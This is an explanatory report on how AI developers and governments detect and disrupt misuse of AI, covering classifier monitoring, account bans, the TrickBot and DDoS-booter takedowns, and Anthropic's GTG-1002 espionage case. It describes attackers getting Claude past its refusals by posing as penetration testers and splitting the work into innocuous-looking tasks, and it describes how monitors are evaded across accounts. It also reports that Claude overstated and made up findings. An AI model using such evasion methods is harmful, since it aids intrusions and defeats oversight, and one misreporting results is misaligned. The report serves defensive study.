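# Proactive disruption of AI misuse by developers and governments before harm occurs

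## What proactive disruption is and how it works

Proactive disruption of AI misuse means finding people who use AI systems to do harm and stopping or hampering them before the harm occurs or spreads. Companies that build large AI models do much of this work by monitoring how customers use their models, closing accounts, warning likely victims and sometimes going to the police. Governments do it too, with powers that companies lack. The practice grew out of cybersecurity, where software firms and police forces were taking down criminal networks long before chatbots were widely used. In February 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began publishing reports on the misuse it had found, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threat intelligence team that publishes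 similar reports.

### Disruption, refusal and response

Disruption is any action that stops or hampers a threat actor's misuse of AI, such as banning accounts, seizing servers or warning targets. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or plans malicious activity. Pre-emption is disruption that comes before the actor has attempted the harm.

In a hypothetical case, a small group wants to steal passwords from a regional hospital's staff by phishing, which means sending emails that appear to come from someone the victim trusts. The group opens five accounts with an AI developer. It uses one to draft payroll reminders, another to translate them, a third to get help with a login page, and two to research the hospital's departments. If the developer closes all five accounts while the emails are still drafts, that is pre-emption. If the emails have already reached 200 employees, but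 a warning from the developer lets the hospital reset passwords before the group can use them, that is disruption but no longer pre-emption. If the group has got into the payroll system and the hospital is paying specialists to clean it up, the work has become incident response, which deals with harm after it occurs.

Disruption differs from training a model to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, puts refusal training in a separate category from detection and intervention in its report on safeguards. Disruption targets the people behind many requests, whereas refusal handles one request at a time. In the hospital example, a polite payroll reminder gives the model no reason to refuse, and a model that did refuse it would be useless to real payroll clerks. Even when the model refuses a request, the account stays open and the group can try again.

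Developers have publicly committed to some of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares twelve companies' published safety policies, all of which include measures against misuse of deployed models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework. But these policies mostly concern severe risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. A phishing group falls well below that level, so a developer that pursues one is usually enforcing its ordinary terms of use.

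### How an investigation runs

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short description of the team's methods, divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The steps probably overlap in practice, but they give a reasonable order for following the hospital case.

Many of the first signals come from classifiers, smaller models that score inputs, outputs or activity and block or flag what looks harmful. The Frontier Model Forum compares several ways developers build them. A language model instructed to judge each conversation is easy to set up but expensive to run at scale. A custom-trained classifier takes longer to build, but it costs less per conversation and can cut off an answer midway. A probe is cheaper still. It is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity as that model produces an answer, and developers generally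 have to retrain it for each new model.

All of these can produce far more false alarms than real cases, because misuse is rare. Suppose a developer handles a million conversations a day, ten of which belong to phishing groups. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations will produce about a thousand false alarms along with the nine real cases. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms but miss some of the nine. The Forum also notes that malicious users can get past some classifiers by spreading their work over several accounts, as the hospital group has done.

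So investigators look beyond the text of conversations. The five accounts may share a payment card or a network address. An email security company may send a tip about suspicious messages, and published research on known groups provides more leads. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

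An investigator who has a lead reads the flagged conversations and follows shared details from one account to the next until the cluster looks complete. This depends on stored records, and the Forum acknowledges the privacy drawbacks of keeping them. The developer can read the draft emails but can't see whether anyone sent them, because that happens outside its service, though the email provider or the hospital would know.

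Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts. Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows", and OpenAI was similarly careful in the phishing case, saying the activity showed "hallmarks consistent with" the requirements of Chinese intelligence. Working hours, language and choice of targets can point towards a country or a known gang, but they don't prove who is responsible. Prosecutors generally need a name, but a developer can close an account without one.

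Banning an account is quick, but choosing when to do it is hard. If the developer closes the first account the day it is found, the group learns that someone is watching and may abandon the other four before anyone has linked them. But if the developer waits until it has mapped all five, the group may send the emails in the meantime. Developers can also use milder measures. The Forum lists blocking or altering a response, ending a session and sending a conversation to a human reviewer, and reserves law enforcement for severe cases.

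The developer can also warn the hospital and give other companies indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a server address or file fingerprint, that others can use to recognise an attack. It can make a referral, which is a report of a user or an operation to police or another authority. The Forum suggests that developers set internal thresholds for alerting government agencies. It also cautions that information shared to help defenders could show other attackers how to carry out an attack.

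Finally, the developer changes its safeguards. It might use the hospital group's conversations to train its next classifier, or tighten its checks on new accounts. OpenAI made this case for disruption in its June 2025 threat report, writing that each operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences. This is probably the most lasting result of an investigation, because a better classifier applies to every later user, not just the five banned accounts.

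### Who can do what

No single party in the hospital case has all the evidence. The developer has the drafts, the email provider has the list of recipients, and a hosting company has the fake login page, but only a government can arrest anyone.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts, outputs, account and payment details | Block answers, ban accounts, change safeguards, warn victims, make referrals | A view of off-platform events; any hold over models that other people run |
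| Other companies (email, hosting, social media, security) | Messages, servers, profiles, traces on victims' machines | Filter mail, remove pages and profiles, publish indicators of compromise, bring civil suits | The actor's conversations with an AI model |
| Governments | Evidence from legal orders, intelligence agencies and foreign partners | Compel disclosure, seize servers, prosecute, act abroad | Routine access to a developer's usage data |

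Governments' actions abroad range from requests to foreign police to military operations. Under the US doctrine of persistent engagement, for example, military cyber forces continuously confront adversaries on foreign networks instead of waiting for an attack. Governments also test new models and warn the public about what those models can do, which shapes everyone else's priorities.

### What limits a ban

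Banning an account does not block the method its owner used. Sometimes that method is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to refuse. If the hospital group has found one, anyone who learns of it can use it from a new account until the developer fixes the weakness. The difficulty of finding jailbreaks changes over time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's custom-trained classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human testing for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

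Open-weight models are a more basic problem because anyone can download their parameters and run them where the developer can neither monitor use nor withdraw access. The group could move its drafting to one of these models and lose relatively little capability. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Refusal training offers little protection, as the Forum cites research in which further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples undid it.

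Moving to an open-weight model is one form of displacement, in which misuse moves to another account, provider or model after a disruption. There is good evidence that actors have other models to use. In its full October 2025 report, OpenAI described a covert influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If a group already has accounts with three providers and one bans it, the group can continue with the other two, perhaps after a delay of a few days.

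Bans are still useful. Opening new accounts takes time and money, especially where a developer verifies identities, and each move gives investigators another chance to spot the group. But bans only delay attackers and add to their expenses, and this benefit shrinks quickly if the developer doesn't share its findings.

### The pace of the models

The value of a delay depends on how fast the models are improving. Some of the most careful measurements come from AISI, a government organisation that tests advanced models in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. Its staff give models self-contained hacking exercises and measure or estimate how long each one would take a human expert. From the results they calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at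 80% reliability.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raised the implied annual growth from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI published these figures in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

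AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimates. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so there is little data at the top of the scale. For most tasks, experts estimated the human time instead of measuring it. The trend is also based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them changes the 4.7-month figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

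The token budget matters more. AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that raising the cap to 50 million increased the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, which shortened the doubling time by more than a third. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024. Together, these results seem to support a doubling time of a few months, but a more exact figure depends on how much computing the tester is willing to pay for.

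These were short exercises without defenders. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a harder test, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The faster model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, a week-long investigation is of limited use against an attack that can run overnight. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not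 days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Five questions to ask of a case

The targets of disruption range from a handful of scam accounts to state espionage, and a result that counts as a success against one may count as a failure against another. Five questions make the cases easier to compare.

The way the misuse was noticed is evidence of how well the developer's monitoring works. If its own classifiers caught the hospital group, they might catch the next one too. If it acted only because an email company called, its monitoring missed the group, and other groups may still be at work.

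Pre-emption differs from later disruption in how far the misuse had progressed when it was disrupted. This is often the hardest thing to establish, because the evidence tends to be off-platform.

Response time includes both the time from the first misuse to its discovery and the time from discovery to action. A company may ban a group within a day of discovering the misuse but have been serving that group for months.

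Banning a group also stops the developer from seeing what the group does next. If the developer sees no further activity, the group may have given up or switched to another model.

The developer usually holds the logs, decides whom to ban and writes the public report, and it has a commercial interest in looking both vigilant and safe. Victims, courts, governments or security companies with their own evidence can help verify the report. In OpenAI's phishing case, Proofpoint and Volexity had tracked the groups independently, which supports the claim that the groups were real. Their evidence can't confirm what the groups asked ChatGPT to do, or how much the answers helped them.

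## Earlier takedowns of criminal networks: TrickBot and DDoS-for-hire

Two older cybersecurity cases are especially useful for judging what AI developers do now. The US military and Microsoft both targeted the TrickBot criminal network, and academics measured in detail the effects of police seizures of DDoS-for-hire services. Few comparable studies have examined AI developers' account bans, so these older cases are the best available guide to what a takedown can achieve.

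### From deterrence to persistent engagement

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would do them more harm than good. *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2017) argued that the United States was wrong to base its cyber policy on deterrence.

Nuclear deterrence works if nobody launches a missile, so success means the absence of action. But computer networks are always connected, and states and criminals probe them every day. Harknett called cyberspace "an environment of constant action" in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017). Threatening to retaliate for a major attack does little to stop thousands of small intrusions, each too minor to justify retaliation. Harknett and his co-author therefore wanted the US to engage its opponents continuously, using cyber operations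 to gain an advantage instead of threatening force.

US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted this approach in 2018 under the name persistent engagement. The Pentagon's cyber strategy added the related idea of "defend forward", or acting against malicious activity at its source before it reaches American networks. Emily Goldman, a US government strategist, developed the theory further with Fischerkeller and Harknett. She told a NATO conference in May 2025 that the aim with adversaries was "to constrain their options before they act" (The Republic of Agora, 2025).

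Critics worry most about escalation. A paper from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, warned that persistent engagement would probably provoke new forms of retaliation and speed up the spread of offensive tools. Supporters reply that rival states already compete within tacit limits, well below armed conflict, and that constant contact helps to define those limits. They call this "agreed competition", a term that Miller and Pollard (2019) discuss in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*. The dispute was still going in October 2026, when *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, 2026) answered two more critics on whether the approach is stable and noted that many countries had drawn on it in their national strategies.

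The political scientist Joseph Nye criticised the theory more mildly in *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019). He thought states need not choose between persistence and deterrence, because offensive operations can also make attackers expect greater losses. The theory's supporters have since moved somewhat closer to his view. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, which Fischerkeller co-wrote, presents defence, persistence and deterrence as working together, but still puts persistence first.

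There is also little public evidence that the doctrine works. Nye reported that American officials credited offensive operations with stopping Russian disruption of the 2018 congressional election. That may be true, but the claim came from the government that ran the operations, and outsiders can't tell what the Russian operators would otherwise have done.

Another objection is that these operations can affect bystanders. Criminals often run their attacks through other people's computers, so disrupting them may interfere with a household's router or a company's server in a third country. One response is to have courts authorise much of the work and internet providers carry it out openly. In October 2020, Cyber Command targeted TrickBot through a military operation, while Microsoft used a court order against the same network.

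### TrickBot, October 2020

TrickBot was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. According to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020), it had infected over a million devices since late 2016. Its operators stole banking passwords and sold other criminals access to the infected machines. Some of these buyers installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Before the presidential election on 3 November 2020, Microsoft and the US government feared that someone would use ransomware against voter rolls or the systems that report results.

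Cyber Command's part is poorly documented. Commenters on Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020) discussed a fake update that directed infected computers to their own address for instructions, which would cut them off from the real control servers. If that account is right, the military changed settings on many computers without their owners' knowledge or consent, though it probably did those owners more good than harm.

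Microsoft's investigators studied about 61,000 samples of the TrickBot malware and traced the addresses of the servers that issued instructions. A federal court in Virginia then allowed Microsoft and its partners to disable those addresses, cut off access to the servers' contents and block the operators from leasing replacements. For the first time, Microsoft also claimed that the criminals had infringed copyright by misusing its software code. Many countries have copyright law but lack good computer crime laws, so the claim gave the company a way to act in more places. Microsoft later went to court over stolen access to its AI services as well.

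Microsoft was too optimistic when it announced the operation on 12 October and said the operators could no longer start new infections or activate ransomware already in place. Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that the botnet was not completely disabled, and several security companies saw little sign of a major impact, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*.

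Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), published eight days later, reports that the company had disabled 62 of the 69 core servers it originally identified. The operators then tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft disabled 58 of them, bringing the total to 120 of 128, or 94%, by 18 October. Microsoft went back to court for further orders as new servers appeared. At its fastest, it found a server, settled the legal basis and had it shut down in under three hours.

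The 94% figure is higher than the 90% of original servers that Microsoft disabled because it also counts replacements that the operators added and Microsoft quickly shut down. The gang's attempts to rebuild therefore raised the percentage. The figure also covers only servers that Microsoft knew about. The claim that rebuilding was going badly did have some outside support. Vumetric's *Microsoft Says Most TrickBot Servers Are Down* (2020) recounts that the security company Intel 471 found that new control servers could not respond to infected machines.

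The operators also adapted in ways that don't show up in a count of servers. Microsoft and others saw them trying to use a competing criminal group to deliver malware that TrickBot had previously delivered itself. This displacement began within about a week. Microsoft thought this would be a poor substitute for the gang's own network, and said its main aim had always been to hamper TrickBot around the election. By that standard, forcing the gang to spend October setting up servers was worthwhile even if it recovered later. But Microsoft's figures stop 16 days before the vote and cover servers, not ransomware attacks, so they can't be used to determine how many attacks the operation prevented.

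### The DDoS-for-hire seizures

Takedowns have been better measured for a pettier crime, distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for hire. In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to people with no technical skill, often for a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. The attacks usually last only five to ten minutes, but there are many of them. According to US prosecutors cited by Krebs on Security, a single booter, IPStresser, had over two million registered users and had launched 30 million attacks.

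Police had tried closing booters before. The FBI seized 15 of them in December 2018, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one was attracting substantial traffic at a new web address within three days. Its operator had bought the address six months earlier and kept it in reserve, and customers could log in with their old passwords.

The next campaign was much bigger. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters and warned anyone who registered, and police bought search advertisements telling potential customers that the attacks were illegal.

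*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied both waves. Police gave the researchers unusual access by redirecting the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted, which logged over 20 million requests. The researchers also collected forum posts, messages from the booters' chat channels, and estimates of traffic to the replacement sites.

To measure the attacks themselves, the researchers used four sources covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two were Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy servers that look like the vulnerable machines booters exploit. The decoys record each attempt to use them. The third was Netscout, a company that helps customers withstand DDoS attacks. For the fourth, they visited 207 booter sites every Monday and noted how many attacks each one advertised. Booters have a reason to exaggerate, but a sudden jump would have stood out in the weekly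 figures.

The study used an interrupted time series design. The researchers modelled weekly attack counts with negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary a lot from week to week. They allowed for the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimated how far the counts after each seizure departed from what the model would otherwise predict. A coefficient of *b* in this model multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *b*, so the coefficient of −0.4991 for the first wave in the Hopscotch data gives a multiplier of 0.61, or 39% fewer attacks than expected.

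The table converts the study's other coefficients in the same way. Its last column gives the modelled change at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

| Source of attack counts | Approximate weekly attacks before and after first wave | Modelled change after first wave (95% interval) | Modelled change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62% to −3%) | −37% |
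| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63% to −13%) | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26% to −4%) | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20% to −5%) | −9%, not significant |

UDP is an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. Netscout's counts of attacks using TCP, the other main protocol, did not change significantly, which suggests that the seizures affected booters rather than DDoS attacks in general.

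Vu and colleagues estimate that global attack volume fell by 20–40% after the first wave of seizures. All four of their sources show a fall, but the intervals are wide. In two of the four, attacks dropped by about as much at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The data cover only two Christmases, so it's hard to separate the effect of the police from a holiday lull. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

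The fall lasted about six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Hopscotch counts had passed their earlier level.

Individual booters came back much faster than that. Of the 48 in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never returned. Most of the new web addresses closely resembled the old ones, but the replacement sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals.

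The seized businesses shrank sharply, but the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers went elsewhere. The two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters advertised, survived both waves. New, smaller services made up the rest of the recovery. About a quarter of the internet addresses that connected to the seized sites connected to more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

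### Why the second wave did less

The May 2023 seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources. All 11 booters returned, half of them within 42 hours.

Much of this is probably because police were now dealing with the operators least likely to quit. Nine of the 11 had already lost their domains in December and come back. Those operators had also learned from the first seizure. After buying a new domain, they typically had a working site on it within two hours, compared with eight in the first wave. They had begun moving to foreign registrars, which US police can't easily compel to cooperate. US firms had registered 88% of the domains seized in December but only 69% of those seized in May.

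The second wave, in May, was also much smaller. If part of the December fall was a Christmas lull, the two waves' effects may have differed less than they seem to. The researchers suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, or that wearing down the rest may take more than two waves. Two waves are too few to decide between these explanations.

The campaign may have done more to change attitudes. On a large hacking forum, the researchers found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, and fewer people claiming that booters were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, by the same team, argues that even brief disruption is worthwhile around Christmas and school holidays, when attacks do the most damage, and that reducing booters to a niche service for committed criminals would be a win in itself. I think this describes the benefit correctly, though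 it is a more modest benefit than the word "takedown" implies.

Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024. In March 2026, the US Justice Department disrupted botnets made up of more than three million hacked devices. Randolph Barr, a security executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* (2026), expected the botnets to be rebuilt because "the devices and business model remain".

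### What the US government now asks of companies

US policy has meanwhile moved towards more disruption, with companies playing a larger part. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, the White House promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". It also said the country must defeat adversaries before they breach American systems, which is close to the earlier idea of defending forward.

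The seven-page strategy does not specify what companies should do. US law generally forbids anyone to enter a computer system without permission, even to stop a criminal who is using it. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role In Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) that the strategy does not endorse companies conducting offensive cyber operations on their own.

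On 12 August 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), ordering the creation of a programme in which vetted US companies carry out surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security run the programme, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Its targets include groups engaged in ransomware, phishing and fraud, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026). A company still can't "hack back" without joining the programme, signing a contract and getting express government approval.

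The programme excludes groups associated with foreign states, but this rule could be hard to apply. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, note that some criminals work for governments part of the time, or with their tacit approval. Establishing whether a group has such ties could take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then. Companies have also raised concerns about legal liability and retaliation against their staff. Shah and Harding add that a company that cannot coordinate with the government beforehand could accidentally disrupt an American intelligence or military operation. By late September, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was publicly defending the programme, according to *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*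 (Geller, 2026).

None of this changes what an AI developer may do on its own service, and the programme matters more for activity elsewhere. Shah and Harding recommend that the White House set metrics for the programme, but these would assess whether the right departments are overseeing it, not whether crime falls.

### What it takes to measure a takedown

Microsoft's results and those of Vu and colleagues support such different conclusions mainly because Microsoft counted servers and Vu and colleagues counted attacks. To judge whether a takedown reduced harm, an investigator needs a baseline, a measure of harm taken from a source outside the operation, and a long enough follow-up.

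The baseline is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Simply comparing the weeks before and after the December seizures would have meant counting any Christmas lull as an effect of the police action. A comparison group helps separate the two. When Britain's National Crime Agency ran advertisements in the UK in 2017 and 2018 warning that DDoS attacks were illegal, attacks on UK targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. This is fairly good evidence that the advertisements worked, especially since the effect vanished soon after they stopped. An AI developer could similarly compare a scam it disrupted with similar scams it left alone, although it would rarely want to do that on purpose.

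Harm has to be measured somewhere other than on the service that was shut down. The booters had nearly collapsed, judging by visits to their websites, but the decoy servers were soon recording as many attacks as before. Similarly, a developer that sees fewer suspicious conversations after a round of bans can't tell from that alone whether harm has fallen. For a phishing group, better evidence would be how many malicious emails email providers intercept, or how many employees have their passwords stolen.

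The effects of a disruption have to be tracked for long enough to see whether they last. A report on the booters written in early January 2023 would have described a large fall in attacks, but one written in late February would have described a full recovery. Other groups may take more or less than six weeks to recover, since a state espionage unit and a teenager running a booter have very different resources. But a developer's report published a few days after a ban comes too early to show a lasting effect, and supports only the claim that the developer found and closed the accounts.

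## The espionage campaign Anthropic stopped in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. The company investigated for about ten days and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into companies and government agencies. It published its account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

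The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It did not publish an exact number or name any victims.

### How the operation worked

Before the attacks began, the operators built a software framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs of the kind security professionals use. The framework connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software.

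Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work in the intrusions. People made the larger decisions, at perhaps four to six points in each attack, according to a shorter Anthropic post with the same title.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Surveying the target | Listed its systems and looked for weaknesses | Whether to move on to breaking in |
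| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested code to exploit it | Whether to use that code |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

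Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, far too fast for a person to type each one. The shorter post originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.

Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

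Even so, attackers' use of Claude had changed quickly. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that as recently as March 2025, attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware or phishing emails.

### Why no single request looked harmful

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to attack other people's networks, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Many companies pay for such tests, in which testers scan networks, try passwords and exploit flaws much as a spy would. Unlike spies, testers have the owner's permission, which is hard to establish from the text of a request.

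The operators also divided the harmful job into requests that each looked harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack. The hospital phishing group did the same with its five accounts. Its requests look suspicious only when someone sees them together and notices that they concern the same hospital.

Any monitor that judges one message at a time has this problem, however accurate it is. The evidence of harm is in the combination of requests, so a stricter monitor would mostly block more legitimate users. In the GTG-1002 operation, the framework tracked the whole attack while each copy of Claude received a small task without the wider context.

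Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. This reflects well on the company's monitoring, which apparently didn't depend on a tip from a victim. But Anthropic didn't explain which of its systems flagged the activity, or how long the group had been active by then. According to Klein, the operators took weekends off and once paused for a Chinese holiday, so the campaign probably lasted more than a few days.

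### Monitoring whole conversations and groups of accounts

One remedy is to let the monitor read the whole conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much this helps. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working for a user, some with decomposition attacks and others harmless, and compared 17 kinds of monitor. Most monitors gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that a monitor flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts.

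Google's Gemma 4 model, used as the monitor, caught 78% of the decomposition attacks when given only the agent's current message and 96% when given the whole conversation up to that point.

The timing of the alarms was much worse. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful step but before the attacker's goal was complete. The monitor that read the whole conversation raised its first alarm in that window in only 17% of the attacks, compared with 33% for the one that read single messages. The best monitor, which picked out relevant quotations from the conversation before scoring them, reached 50%.

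Nearly all the badly timed alarms were too early. The researchers count these as failures because the developer would interrupt an agent that hadn't yet done anything harmful. Some of them might be useful to a team trying to pre-empt an attack, since many concerned preparatory steps. But the monitors also raised alarms when the agent was about to refuse. On most of the models tested, even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step.

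The 96% figure also depends on allowing so many false alarms that they would overwhelm the investigators at a large AI service. The transcripts were synthetic, and a single model wrote all of the agent's replies, so the results may not carry over to real users or to attackers trying to avoid a monitor.

Reading whole conversations doesn't help much if the attacker uses a new account for each task. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used the GTG-1002 case to illustrate this problem. They built a test attack in which one AI agent divided hacking exercises among several others, each working in a separate conversation. A standard monitor caught it a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

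Their own monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, in the usual way. It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from all other accounts. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious pieces together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests get this far, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

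Brown and colleagues then hid their attacks among harmless conversations. The false-alarm rate here is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught by standard monitor | Attacks caught by cross-account monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 2–3% | 75% | Up to 87% |
| 100 | 1.47% | 55% | 66% |

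The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In the researchers' tests, this moderate improvement shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. A large AI service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They made over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs and found ways to stop it from grouping related requests, which led the researchers to change the design. The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same jailbreak across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still get some through.

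Other researchers have tried to do without account information. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, grouped requests purely by content and detected over 76% of malicious goals in their test data, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A later paper with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), concludes that monitoring across requests can't reliably stop these attacks without a further safeguard, such as a dependable way to link identities. Shared payment cards and network addresses may therefore be as useful to investigators as the content of the conversations.

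### What Anthropic did

Anthropic banned accounts as it found them instead of waiting to identify the whole network. During the same ten days, the company notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started developing new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts or sessions, the problem that Brown and colleagues address. Anthropic's report includes no measurements of these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would catch a similar group sooner.

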